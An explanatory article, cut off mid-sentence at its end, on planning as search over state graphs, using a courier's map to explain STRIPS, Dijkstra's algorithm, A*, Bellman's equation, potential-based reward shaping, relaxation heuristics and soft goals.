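# Planning as search over state graphs: how goals and values are represented in agents that plan

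## What does it mean to describe an agent as a planner?

In artificial intelligence and cognitive science, planning means choosing actions by using a model to predict their results. It is usually represented mathematically as a graph, in which each node is a possible situation and each edge is an action that turns one situation into another. The agent looks for a path from its present situation to one that meets its goal. *Computational Models of Planning* (Geffner, 2013) contrasts this model-based approach with two others, in which a programmer or evolution hardwires the response, or the agent learns it by trial and error or from examples. The approaches can be combined, and Geffner still counts an agent as a planner if it learns a model and then uses it to decide what to do.

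### A courier's map

A courier starts at a depot, S, with a parcel for an address, G. All the streets run one way. Three routes lead from S to G. Each passes through one place, and driving through it disturbs some of the residents.

| Route | Minutes | People disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| S→A→G | 2 + 2 = 4 | 10 |
| S→B→G | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 |
| S→C→G | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 |

The courier can also take a side loop that returns to the depot after 4 minutes. The street from S to D takes 1 minute, D to E takes 1, and E back to S takes 2. The full example has seven places and nine streets, enough to illustrate the basic terms of planning.

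| Term | Meaning | On the courier's map |
|---|---|---|
| State | A complete description, within the model, of how things stand at one moment | The courier is at B |
| Action | Something the agent can do in a given state | At S, take the street to A |
| Transition | The change of state that an action produces | Taking that street moves the courier from S to A |
| State graph | The states as nodes, with an edge wherever one action leads from one state to another | The seven places and nine streets |
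| Initial state | The state from which the agent starts | The courier is at S |
| Goal state | A state that satisfies the condition the agent is trying to bring about | The courier is at G |
| Plan | A sequence of actions leading from the initial state to a goal state | Drive to A, then to G |
| Policy | A rule that gives an action for every state, not only for those on one path | From S drive to A; from A, B or C to G; from D to E; from E to S; at G, stop |
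| Path cost | The sum of the costs of the edges along a path | 2 + 2 = 4 minutes through A |
| Markov decision process (MDP) | A state graph in which actions may have chance outcomes and each step may carry a reward | One time in ten, a diversion sends the courier from S to B instead of A |

The simplest formal version, usually called classical planning, as in Geffner, has a finite set of states, a known initial state s₀ and a set of goal states. Each state s has a set of actions available to the agent. Taking action a in state s leads to a single state, f(a, s), and has a positive cost, c(a, s). A plan is a sequence of actions a₀, …, aₙ in which each aᵢ is available in sᵢ and leads to sᵢ₊₁ = f(aᵢ, sᵢ), and the last state, sₙ₊₁, is a goal state. The plan's cost is the sum of the c(aᵢ, sᵢ), and the plan is optimal if no other plan costs less.

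By this definition the courier has infinitely many plans, because the courier can go round the loop any number of times before heading to G. Going round twice and then taking the route through A is a valid plan that takes 12 minutes. Only S→A→G is optimal, at 4 minutes, and search algorithms are designed to find such a path without listing all the others.

A state must describe the situation completely. If the courier might have left the parcel behind, "at G" is no longer a complete description, because being at G with the parcel and being at G without it are two states, and only one of them is a goal state. Completeness is relative to the model, so the description can omit the weather as long as neither the goal nor the effect of any action depends on it.

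A plan and a policy come to the same thing while every action has a certain result. In Geffner's terms a classical plan is open-loop, meaning that the agent carries it out without consulting any observations on the way. Chance breaks the equivalence. In an MDP a set of probabilities, written Pₐ(s′|s), takes the place of the function f, and the agent sees which state it has actually landed in. With the diversion, the instruction "take the street from A to G" is useless one time in ten, because the courier is standing at B. The policy has an entry for B. If the first leg takes 2 minutes wherever it ends, the policy's expected cost is 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.2 minutes, still well under the 8 minutes of setting out for B on purpose. An optimal policy, in this setting, is one that reaches the goal at the lowest expected cost. (One can equally count each minute as a reward of −1 and ask for the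 highest expected total.)

### Model, goal and search

A planner has three parts. The *world model* is the agent's representation of the states and what its actions do, which here is the map with its travel times. The *goal* defines success, which here means being at G, preferably soon. The *search procedure* takes the model and the goal and returns a plan.

A textbook section, *Problem Solving as Search*, explains why the third part is needed. Whoever sets an agent a problem usually describes how to recognise a solution but not how to produce one. Newell and Simon (1976) similarly defined a problem as a test for solutions together with a generator of candidates. In chess, their example, anyone can test for checkmate, but they knew of no generator that produced only winning moves.

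The parts are separate, so one can change while the others stay the same. If the courier's goal changes to C, the same search over the same map returns S→C at 5 minutes, and nobody has to teach the courier the new route. If the street from A to G closes, the same search for the original goal returns S→B→G at 8 minutes. UNSW's *Agents*, a set of lecture slides, describes planning agents as flexible because the knowledge behind their decisions is explicit and can be modified. Such agents are slower, though, because they have to plan before they act.

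The separation also makes behaviour harder to interpret. Suppose the courier drives S→B→G on an ordinary day, when the route through A would have been 4 minutes quicker. The courier's map may be out of date and show the street from A to G as taking 20 minutes. Or the map may be accurate and the goal may rule out disturbing more than nine people, which excludes A and leaves B as the quickest permitted route. Or the map may be accurate and the goal may have no such limit, but the search stopped at the first route it found. An observer who sees only the van's route on one trip cannot tell which explanation is correct.

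Travel times involve both the world model and the goal. The model records that the street from S to A takes 2 minutes and how many people live along it. The goal determines whether the agent cares about either.

### From the General Problem Solver to STRIPS

The picture goes back to the American researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s were writing programs to solve problems that people find hard. Their General Problem Solver, or GPS, was the first AI planner and one of the first AI programs, according to Geffner. Newell and Simon described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, dated 30 December 1958. In 1976 they called it perhaps the first program designed to separate general problem-solving mechanisms from the demands of a particular kind of task. GPS used *means-ends analysis*, in which the program compares the current situation with the desired one,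 picks out a difference, and selects an operator (an action, in the vocabulary above) that is relevant to reducing it. If the operator does not apply yet, reaching a situation where it does becomes a subgoal.

Simon and Newell, in *Human Problem Solving*, distinguished the *task environment*, which is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it, from the *problem space*, which is how a particular solver represents it. The nodes of a problem space are states of the solver's knowledge, and the solver moves between them until it knows the answer. The graph a planner searches therefore depends on how the planner represents the problem, and this affects how hard the problem is to solve. One of their examples is a knockout tennis tournament with 109 entrants, where the question is how to pair the players so as to need the fewest matches. Someone who searches through all possible trees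 of pairings will never finish. Someone who counts the remaining players after each match sees that every match eliminates exactly one, so any arrangement takes 108 matches.

STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, combined the search strategy of GPS with a richer description of the world. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) outlined the program before it was complete, and Fikes and Nilsson (1971) reported a first working version. It was built for a robot that had to navigate and push objects, so a state is a list of facts, such as "the robot is at a" and "box B is at b". An action has a *precondition*, the facts that must hold before the robot can take it, and *effects*, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. Pushing an object from m to n requires both the robot and the object to be at m. It deletes those two facts and adds that both are at n. In the same notation, the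 courier's drive from S to A requires "at S", deletes it and adds "at A".

In a small example from the 1971 paper, the robot is at a and the goal is for it to be at b.

1. The program tries to prove the goal from the current facts and fails. It treats the unfinished proof as the difference between the current state and the goal.
2. It looks for an action whose effects would let the proof continue, and finds "go from m to b", with m still open.
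3. The precondition of that action, "the robot is at m", becomes the new subgoal.
4. The current facts already satisfy the subgoal if m is a. The program applies "go from a to b" to its list of facts, and in the resulting list the goal holds.

STRIPS assumes that everything an action's description leaves out stays the same. This was its answer to the *frame problem*, the difficulty of saying what an action does not affect. Green's earlier planner treated the whole task as one theorem to prove, and it needed explicit axioms stating, for instance, that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes thought it far more efficient to name only what changes.

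Describing states with facts also keeps the model compact. The textbook section *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* describes a delivery robot with four possible locations and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is carrying coffee. That gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states, and each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number. Adding the robot's battery level to a table of transitions would mean redoing every row. A dozen STRIPS actions describe the same transitions. In a later retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson recalled that research on automatic planning concentrated for many years on this simple state-space formulation, often using the representation STRIPS introduced.

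### Planning as description and planning as mechanism

Fikes and Nilsson distinguished applying an operator from executing the routine that goes with it. Executing the routine moves the robot, whereas applying the operator changes only a list of facts while the program is still looking for a plan. *Problem Solving as Search* reserves the word "search" for this internal process of looking for a plan, as distinct from searching in the world, such as when a robot lifts cushions to look for keys.

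Calling an agent a planner can be a claim about behaviour, that the agent's actions form a good plan for some state graph, goal and set of costs. It can also be a claim about mechanism, that something inside the agent represents states the agent is not currently in and works out which actions would lead to them. People easily shift between the two meanings. *Goal-Directedness*, a wiki page on the online forum LessWrong, draws a related distinction between agents with an internal representation of a desired end state and agents whose policies merely make their surroundings converge on one.

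A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 can be described as a planner, even though it has no model of what its actions do and does no search. In this description, temperatures are the states, heating is an action, and roughly 20 degrees is the goal. Reasoning this way predicts the device's behavior correctly on most days. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine is sometimes correct if done conservatively. He held that it is most straightforward for simple devices of known structure, such as thermostats, and most useful for machines whose structure is largely unknown. The thermostat contains only a comparison between a reading and a setting. The setting is something like a replaceable goal, since turning the dial changes what the thermostat brings about. If somebody leaves a window open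 in January, the heating just runs, whereas a planner with the window in its model and a way to close it could consider doing so.

Habit is harder to distinguish from planning. Suppose a second courier has driven S→A→G every morning for years and now takes the turns without thinking. On an ordinary day, this courier and the planning courier take the same streets and arrive in 4 minutes. If the dispatcher announces that the street from A to G is closed, the planning courier removes it from the map and goes through B. The habitual courier still drives to A and gets stuck, because no other street leaves A.

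Even that test is not decisive, because the second courier might have learned a separate response for closures. The UNSW slides warn that an agent may appear to plan ahead while it only applies reactive rules that a programmer wrote or that it learned from experience. On this map, S is the only place with a choice of streets, so a single memorised turn reproduces the planner's behaviour for any one goal. Each new goal or closure may require another memorised turn, while the planner needs only the map, so tests of behaviour give stronger evidence of planning when they cover more varied situations.

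The claim about mechanism can also hold when the claim about behaviour seems to fail. The courier with the outdated map does search, but takes 8 minutes to make a trip that could take 4. An observer has to guess both the goal and the faulty map to recognise that trip as good planning.

Simon and Newell had met the same gap with an earlier program, the Logic Theorist, which found proofs in symbolic logic. Its success showed that a handful of operations on symbols are enough to do a task that takes thought in people, but not that people do it that way. They compared this to a conjuring trick, where a spectator can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat without having explained how it got there. By their standard, a program explains human problem solving only to the extent that its processes are the same as the human ones, and getting the same answers cannot establish that.

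## How does a planner find the shortest path?

A reader can find the quickest route on the courier's map by looking at it, but a larger map has far too many routes to compare one at a time. Search algorithms therefore keep one number for each state instead of one for each plan. This works because the beginning of a shortest path is itself a shortest path. If the quickest way from S to G goes through A, the part from S to A must be the quickest way between those two points, since otherwise the courier could replace it with a quicker one.

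### Dijkstra's algorithm

*A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs* (Dijkstra, 1959) turned this fact into a search method that works on any graph with no negative edge lengths. For each state it has reached, the algorithm records the length of the shortest path found so far and the last edge on that path. It then repeats two steps.

1. Of the states it has reached but not yet settled, it takes the one with the lowest cost and *settles* it, which makes that cost final.
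2. It follows each edge out of that state. If this leads to a new state, or to an unsettled one at a lower cost than before, it records the cost and the edge.

It stops when it settles the goal. On the courier's map it does the following.

| State settled | Minutes from S | Reached but not yet settled |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | D 1, A 2, B 4, C 5 |
| D | 1 | A 2, E 2, B 4, C 5 |
| A | 2 | E 2, B 4, G 4, C 5 |
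| E | 2 | B 4, G 4, C 5 |
| G | 4 | B 4, C 5 |

The last edge recorded for G comes from A, and the one for A comes from S, so the shortest path is S→A→G. B and G tie at 4 minutes, and in the table the algorithm settles G first because it is the goal. Settling B first would have given the same path, because the route to G through B takes 8 minutes.

When the algorithm settles A at 2 minutes, that cost is final because no other path from S to A can be faster. Any other path has to leave the settled states somewhere, and the first unsettled state it reaches already has a cost of at least 2. The rest of the path can only add time. If some street had a negative cost, the rest of the path might bring the total below 2, so the settled cost might not be final.

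For a graph with n states and m edges, a good implementation of Dijkstra's algorithm takes time proportional to m + n log n at worst. Roditty and Kadria (2026), in *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm*, explain that the n log n seemed hard to avoid because the algorithm sorts states by distance as it visits them, and sorting n numbers can take about n log n comparisons. *Universal Optimality of Dijkstra via Beyond-Worst-Case Heaps* (2023) showed that, with a suitable data structure, Dijkstra's algorithm produces this order as fast as any algorithm can on any given graph with worst-case edge costs. But the distances are useful without the order. Duan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths*, found an algorithm that takes time proportional to m(log n)^(2/3), the first to beat Dijkstra's bound on directed graphs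 with few edges per state. *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) lowered the bound again, and Grishin and Zabokritskiy (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Directed SSSP in Sparse and Intermediate-Density Graphs*, lowered it slightly further.

All of these algorithms compute the distance from one state to every other. A planner with a single goal can also save work by using information about where the goal is. Dijkstra's algorithm doesn't use this information, so it settles D and E before G even though both lie in the wrong direction. In Geffner's example of finding a route from Los Angeles to New York on a map of North America, the algorithm first finds the shortest path to every city closer to Los Angeles than New York is, including Mexico City.

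### A* and the straight line

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, described an algorithm called A* (pronounced "A star") that takes the goal's position into account. (Nils Nilsson went on to develop STRIPS with Fikes.) A* chooses the next state by the lowest value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

where g(s) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to s, and h(s) is a *heuristic*, a cheap estimate of the distance from s to the goal.

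The courier can use the straight-line distance to G, converted to minutes at the highest speed any street allows. This gives 4 minutes for S, 2 for A, 4 for B, 5 for C, 5 for D, 6 for E and 0 for G. *Expanding* a state means looking up the streets that leave it. The search then runs as follows.

1. A* starts with S, where f = 0 + 4 = 4, and expands it. This gives A 2 + 2 = 4, D 1 + 5 = 6, B 4 + 4 = 8 and C 5 + 5 = 10.
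2. A has the lowest f, so A* expands it and reaches G with f = 4 + 0 = 4.
3. G now has the lowest f, so A* stops and returns S→A→G.

A* expands only S and A. Dijkstra's algorithm settled D right after S because D is only a minute from S, but A* does not expand D, because a route through D would take at least 6 minutes even if a straight road ran from D to G.

Setting h to 0 everywhere turns A* back into Dijkstra's algorithm, and if every estimate is exactly right, A* goes directly to the goal. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael also proved that, ties aside, no algorithm that guarantees a shortest path from the same information expands fewer states. Their proof assumes the consistency condition defined below, and it doesn't count the time spent computing the estimates. They point out that if a city lies x miles east and y miles north of the goal, computing the straight-line distance requires a square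 root. The estimate (x + y)/2 is never larger than that distance and takes less arithmetic, so it may save time overall even though A* then expands a few more states.

### Why A* returns a shortest path

The guarantee depends on two properties of the heuristic. Write h*(s) for the true distance to goal from s.

- A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates, so h(s) ≤ h*(s) for every state s.
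- A heuristic is *consistent* if it is 0 at every goal state and h(u) ≤ c(u, v) + h(v) for every edge from u to v, where c(u, v) is the cost of the edge. The estimate can't fall by more than the cost of the step.

(In the 1968 paper "admissible" describes an algorithm that always finds an optimal path. Later writers, including Geffner, apply the word to the heuristic.)

Every consistent heuristic is also admissible. For any path from s to the goal, including the cheapest, adding up the inequality along the path cancels the estimates in between and leaves h(s) ≤ the cost of the path. The courier's heuristic is consistent. For example, 4 ≤ 2 + 2 for the street from S to A, and 5 ≤ 1 + 6 for the street from D to E.

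Suppose A* is about to stop with a path to G that takes 8 minutes, although the shortest path takes 4. Let n be the first state on the 4-minute path that A* hasn't expanded at its true lowest cost. A* recorded that cost for n when it expanded the state before it, so n is waiting to be expanded. Since h(n) is no more than the true remaining cost, f(n) is at most 4. But f(G) is 8, and A* always takes the state with the lowest f, so it would take n before G. A* therefore can't stop with a path longer than the shortest one.

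If an estimate is too high, A* is no longer guaranteed to find the shortest path. For example, if the courier's estimate for A is 7 instead of 2, then f(A) is 9, and A* reaches G through B with f = 8 and stops. The proof also shows that if no estimate is more than k minutes too high, the path A* returns is at most k minutes longer than the shortest one. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael thought this trade-off could be worthwhile. With x + y as the estimate in their road example, A* would usually still find the shortest route, and often with less work.

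So far the proof has used only admissibility. Consistency also keeps A* from expanding the same state twice. Suppose the estimate for D is 0 while the one for S is still 4. Neither is too high, but they are inconsistent, because if G is at least 4 minutes from S, and D is 1 minute from S, then G must be at least 3 minutes from D. A* would expand D unnecessarily. On a map with two routes to the same state, this kind of inconsistency can also make A* expand the state by the slower route first, then reopen it after finding the quicker one. With a consistent heuristic, A* never has to reopen a state, because it has already found the quickest path to each state it expands.

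### Working backwards from the goal

The courier can also find the distances to goal themselves, by starting at G and working backwards. A is 2 minutes from G, B is 4 and C is 5. From S the choices are 2 + 2 through A, 4 + 4 through B and 5 + 5 through C, so S is 4. The only street out of E goes to S, which makes E 2 + 4 = 6, and the only street out of D goes to E, which makes D 1 + 6 = 7. (The side street from S to D would give S a distance of 1 + 7 = 8, which is no improvement.)

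The equation behind each of these sums takes its name from the American mathematician Richard Bellman. Writing d(s) for the distance to goal,

d(s) = min over actions a of [c(a, s) + d(f(a, s))], with d = 0 at every goal state.

In this equation, f(a, s) is the state that action a leads to from state s, as in the definition of a plan. It is unrelated to the f in A*. If actions have chance outcomes, the average of d over the possible next states replaces d(f(a, s)).

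One way to solve the equation is to run the Bellman–Ford algorithm backwards. It starts with 0 at G and infinity at every other state, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation to every state. Roditty and Kadria recall the proof that after i rounds, each state's number is the length of the shortest path from it to G with at most i edges. On the courier's map, the first round fills in A, B and C, the second S, the third E and the fourth D, after which nothing changes.

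*A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2022) describes the same numbers with the sign reversed. Its agents receive a reward of −1 for every step until they reach the goal, so the value of a state under the best policy is minus its distance to the goal. These distances can differ by direction, as when D is 1 minute from S but S is 3 minutes from D. They still obey the triangle inequality, because going from one place to another through a third is never shorter than the shortest route. The true distance to the goal is therefore a consistent heuristic.

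Once the courier has these numbers, they don't need to look ahead as far as G. At each place, they can add the time of each street to the number at its far end and take the street with the lowest total. At S the totals are 4 for A, 8 for B, 8 for D and 10 for C, so the courier goes to A. Choosing this way at every state gives an optimal policy.

The numbers also give places other than G an instrumental value. Being at A is useful to the courier only because G is 2 minutes away. If the parcel's address changes to C, A becomes worthless because there is no route from A to C.

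A planner can learn these numbers while it acts. Geffner describes Learning Real Time A*, which keeps an estimate for each state and, after choosing an action, replaces the current state's estimate with the cost of the action plus the estimate for the next state. Suppose the courier starts with every estimate at 0, always takes the street with the lowest total, and breaks ties in favour of A. On the first trip D has the lowest total, 1 + 0, so the courier goes round the loop before heading through A, and takes 8 minutes. The estimates are then 2 for S, 1 for D, 3 for E and 2 for A. D still has the lowest total at the start of the second trip, so the courier goes round the loop again, which raises the estimates for D and E to 4. On the third trip the total is 5 for D and 4 for A, so the courier drives straight through A, and does the same on every later trip. According to Geffner, repeated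 trips always end in optimal behaviour if the first estimates are admissible and the goal can be reached from every state.

### Changing the costs without changing the best route

Suppose the courier replaces the cost of every street from u to v with

c′(u, v) = c(u, v) − h(u) + h(v).

A street that brings the courier closer to G by the heuristic's reckoning becomes cheaper, and one that leads away becomes dearer.

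| Street | Minutes | Adjusted cost |
|---|---|---|
| S→A | 2 | 2 − 4 + 2 = 0 |
| A→G | 2 | 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 |
| S→B | 4 | 4 − 4 + 4 = 4 |
| B→G | 4 | 4 − 4 + 0 = 0 |
| S→C | 5 | 5 − 4 + 5 = 6 |
| C→G | 5 | 5 − 5 + 0 = 0 |
| S→D | 1 | 1 − 4 + 5 = 2 |
| D→E | 1 | 1 − 5 + 6 = 2 |
| E→S | 2 | 2 − 6 + 4 = 0 |

The routes through A, B and C used to cost 4, 8 and 10, and now they cost 0, 4 and 6, so each has dropped by 4. Along any path, the estimate for each intermediate state is added on the way in and subtracted on the way out. Only the estimates for the two ends are left, so the cost of every path from S to G changes by −h(S) + h(G), which is −4. The order of the routes stays the same, no matter how many times the courier goes round the loop first.

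This makes A* equivalent to Dijkstra's algorithm on the adjusted map. The adjusted cost of reaching a state s is g(s) − h(S) + h(s), which is f(s) − 4, so the two algorithms pick states in the same order. The consistency condition, h(u) ≤ c(u, v) + h(v), means that the adjusted cost of the street from u to v is not negative. Dijkstra's algorithm needs costs that are never negative to settle a state for good, and A* needs a consistent heuristic for the same reason.

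The same cancellation occurs in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, learning can be slow, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. These added rewards can make a bad policy score highest. Suppose the courier loses 1 point a minute and a designer adds 5 points for every street that leads closer to G. The street from E back to S qualifies, so the courier loses 4 points and gains 5 on each trip round the loop. The best policy is therefore to keep circling and never deliver the parcel.

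Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found the form of shaping that avoids this. The designer picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its *potential*, and for each move from s to s′ adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which the agent marks down future rewards. With γ = 1 and Φ = −h, this is the courier's cost adjustment with the sign reversed. Getting 2 minutes closer earns 2 points, and getting 2 minutes further away loses 2, so a trip round the loop earns nothing extra. Chance makes no difference, because the terms cancel along whatever sequence of states the agent happens to pass through. If the potential of the goal is 0, every policy's expected total changes by the same amount, −Φ of the starting state, and the best policy remains the best.

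Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, this is the only kind of change guaranteed to be safe when nothing more is known about the MDP. On a single known map, other changes can be harmless. For example, making the street from C to G ten times slower wouldn't change the courier's best route from S.

The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* give the formula in terms of costs and mention the special case where the potential is the value function. On the courier's map, D then gets its true distance of 7 instead of the estimate of 5. The adjusted cost of S→D rises to 4, that of D→E falls to 0, and the distance to the goal on the adjusted map is 0 from every state. Each street's adjusted cost is then the time the courier wastes by taking it. Shaping with a good heuristic comes close to this. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value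 Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates include the potential. The potential therefore gives the agent a head start without changing its goal.

### Heuristics from easier problems

The standard way to make a heuristic is to *relax* the problem by dropping some of its constraints, then use the answer to the easier problem as the estimate. The straight-line heuristic comes from supposing that a straight road joins every pair of places. If the courier could instead ignore the one-way signs, D would be 1 minute from S in either direction, and so 5 minutes from G. Working out the other places in the same way gives the numbers used above: S 4, A 2, B 4, C 5, D 5, E 6 and G 0.

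The shortest path in a relaxed problem can't be longer than the shortest path in the original, because every plan that worked in the original still works, so the estimate is admissible. It is also consistent, because the relaxed problem keeps the street from u to v, so one way to reach the goal from u is to take that street and then follow the shortest relaxed path from v. Dropping more constraints generally makes the estimate easier to compute but less informative.

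Geffner's other example is the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 frame with one empty square. If tiles could slide over each other, each would need as many moves as its horizontal plus vertical distance from its goal position. The sum of these distances is easy to compute and is never more than the number of moves the puzzle actually takes. Good admissible heuristics have let programs find optimal solutions to Rubik's Cube, which has more than 10¹⁹ states, while examining only a tiny fraction of them.

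In both examples a person thought of the relaxation. A program can also derive one directly from a STRIPS description, whatever the problem is about, and Geffner calls this the key development in modern planning research. The most common method removes every action's delete list, so once a fact becomes true, it stays true. After driving from S to A, for example, the courier counts as being at both places. This is unrealistic, but it makes planning much easier because no step can undo another, and a plan for one part of the goal followed by a plan for another part achieves both.

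Suppose three blocks are stacked with C on A and A on B, and the goal is to have B on C and C on A. The real problem takes four moves: C to the table, A to the table, C back onto A, and B onto C. In the relaxed problem, "C on A" stays true after C has moved, so the estimate is only three moves. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is still hard in general, so planners use any relaxed plan they can find quickly. The resulting estimate may be too high, which makes it unsuitable for finding optimal plans, but it still guides the search well.

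John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that heuristics of this kind tend to depend on the environment much more than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with most road trips, wherever they start and end. Someone who is always short of time does well to look for a free slot in the calendar first, whether planning a meeting or a holiday. His explanation is that an environment imposes the same few constraints on most of the things one might try to do in it, and that relaxing a problem leaves some of those constraints in place. (He makes the point as part of an argument that trained AI systems may come to contain general-purpose search.)

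On the courier's map, this is true of the method but not of the estimates it produces. If the address changes to C, the courier can measure straight lines to C instead, but the old estimate for A is useless. The method can also fail. Suppose the courier still has to reach G but now wants to disturb as few people as possible, however long it takes. The straight-line heuristic still favours A, where driving through disturbs 10 people. The best route goes through C, which disturbs only 4 but has a worse estimate than either A or B. Wentworth's claim seems right as long as the new goal is limited by the same constraint as the old one, which for a courier is usually the time it takes to cross town. If the new goal depends on something else, the planner has to relax a different problem to get a useful heuristic.

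## How can preferences be written as path costs?

A goal alone just sorts outcomes into successes and failures. If the courier only wants to be at G, the routes through A, B and C are equally good, and so is going round the loop fifty times first. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, pointed out that a planner with only a goal has no basis for choosing between plans that succeed, and no guidance when no plan can. Their example is a monkey that wants bananas. Some ways of getting them take a long time or end with the monkey slipping on a peel, and it might rather go without bananas than get them in some of these ways.

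One proposal is to treat a goal as a preference between outcomes that are otherwise the same. Let (γ, r) be an outcome in which γ is true and r describes everything else about it. γ is a goal if the agent finds (γ, r) at least as good as (¬γ, r) for every r that can occur with both. A courier with the goal of arriving within 5 minutes can therefore still prefer a slow, safe trip to a quick one that ends in a crash, because these outcomes differ in more than speed.

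What counts as "everything else" depends on how one describes the outcomes. Wearing a raincoat is good in the rain and a nuisance otherwise, so by this definition "I am wearing a raincoat" isn't a goal. But Wellman and Doyle show that it becomes a goal if one describes the outcomes so that wearing the raincoat can vary only while it is raining. In such cases, they suggest looking for a more fundamental goal, such as "I am dry".

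The definition ranks few outcomes when goals conflict. Suppose the courier wants to arrive within 5 minutes and disturb at most nine people. The route through A meets only the first goal, and the routes through B and C meet only the second. Goals alone rank one outcome above another only if it meets every goal the other meets and the two are the same in every respect the goals don't cover, so they can't rank A against B or C. For the agent to choose, somebody has to specify how strongly it wants each goal and how the goals interact.

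Wellman and Doyle also found that if an agent wants a combination of things, we can infer little about whether it wants each part. This is a problem for planners that split goals into subgoals, as GPS and STRIPS do, because achieving a subgoal can have side effects that the agent dislikes.

### Putting a price on a goal

A *soft goal* is a condition that the agent would like to meet and may give up at a stated price. The utility of a plan π is then the total worth of the soft goals that hold when it ends, minus what the plan costs:

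u(π) = (sum of u(p) over the soft goals p that π achieves) − c(π).

*Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2014; first published in 2009) proves that an ordinary planner can handle soft goals, so no special planner is needed to choose a set of them and then find a low-cost plan to achieve them. The paper rewrites the problem as follows.

1. For each soft goal p, add a hard goal p′, which amounts to "p has been dealt with".
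2. Add an action *collect(p)* that makes p′ true. It costs nothing and requires p to be true.
3. Add an action *forgo(p)* that also makes p′ true. It costs u(p) and requires p to be false.
4. Add an action *end*, after which the agent can only collect and forgo.

The last step is needed because soft goals count only in the final state. Without it, a courier with the soft goal of finishing with a full tank could count that goal as met at the depot and then burn the fuel.

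Every plan π for the original problem has a counterpart π′ that continues with *end* and then one *collect* or *forgo* for each soft goal. Its cost is

c(π′) = c(π) + (worth of the soft goals that π misses) = (worth of all the soft goals) − u(π).

The total worth of the soft goals is the same for every plan, so the cheapest π′ corresponds to the π with the highest utility.

Suppose the courier would prefer to visit B on the way to G. The courier finishes at G with or without that visit, so the state has to record the visit separately, as a fact that becomes true at B and stays true.

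| Route | Minutes | Total if the call is worth 3 | Total if the call is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S→A→G | 4 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| S→B→G | 8 | 8 + 0 = 8 | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| S→C→G | 10 | 10 + 3 = 13 | 10 + 5 = 15 |

The courier goes by A in the first case and by B in the second. The choice changes when the call is worth 4 minutes, because the route through B takes 4 minutes longer.

The same method handles conditions to avoid, because a penalty for ending with p true works like a reward for ending with p false. Percassi and Gerevini's *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* extends the method to preferences about the states a plan passes through.

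Wellman and Doyle had objected to giving each goal a fixed amount of utility, since this asserts far more than people usually mean by a goal. It implies, for example, that a call at B is worth the same whether or not the courier has also called at C. Keyder and Geffner can avoid this by putting prices on combinations, such as a penalty of 10 if p and q are both true, but somebody has to supply the extra numbers. (There are also trade-offs that no set of weights can express.)

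Keyder and Geffner tested the method on problems from the 2008 International Planning Competition. Among planners that guarantee an optimal plan, the best one built for soft goals solved 71 of 180 problems, while an ordinary version of the planner HSP\* solved 78 of the rewritten problems. The version of HSP\* built for soft goals solved only 49, mainly because it computed an optimal plan for roughly every subset of the soft goals. Among planners without the guarantee, the ordinary planner LAMA found the best plan, or tied for it, on almost 90% of 110 problems.

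An earlier comparison by Benton and colleagues favoured a planner built for soft goals over an ordinary planner. Keyder and Geffner attribute this partly to an uninformative heuristic, which led the ordinary planner to forgo every soft goal. They also say the ordinary planner wasted time on the m! orders in which m soft goals can be collected or forgone, which all give the same result. Their own version allows only one order.

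### Rewards that the courier can collect again

A soft goal gives its reward only once. If the courier can collect a reward on every visit to a state, there may be no shortest path. Suppose that each visit to D is worth 5 minutes to the courier. The street from S to D then costs 1 − 5 = −4, so the loop S→D→E→S costs −4 + 1 + 2 = −1. Driving straight through A costs 4, going round the loop once first reduces the total to 3, going round twice reduces it to 2, and so on. Another loop always improves the plan but delays delivery by 4 minutes, so a courier who always prefers the better plan never delivers the parcel.

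Bellman's equation has no solution here either. The only way out of D leads through E back to S, so d(D) = 3 + d(S). Leaving out B and C, which are slower than A, the equation for S becomes

d(S) = min(4, −4 + 3 + d(S)) = min(4, d(S) − 1),

and no finite number satisfies it. Lecture slides from UMass point out that some shortest-path algorithms work with negative costs as long as no cycle has a negative total. If a visit to D were worth only 3 minutes, the street from S to D would cost −2, but the whole loop would cost 1 and S→A→G would again be the shortest path.

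The courier actually values these visits, unlike the bonus in the reward-shaping example, so cancelling the reward for them with potentials would change what the courier wants.

One remedy is to give the reward only for the first visit, which again means recording in the state whether the courier has been to D. Rewards that depend on the past generally need extra information of this kind. Driving straight there costs 4, going round once and then through A costs 8 − 5 = 3, and going round twice costs 12 − 5 = 7, so the courier visits the friend once and then delivers the parcel.

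*Discounting* instead multiplies anything that happens t minutes from now by γᵗ, where γ is less than 1. This makes the total finite even for an endless trip, so the courier can compare circling for ever with going to G. It doesn't guarantee that the parcel arrives. Suppose that γ = 0.9, that each minute costs 1 at the moment it begins, and that delivering the parcel is worth R. Each loop is then worth

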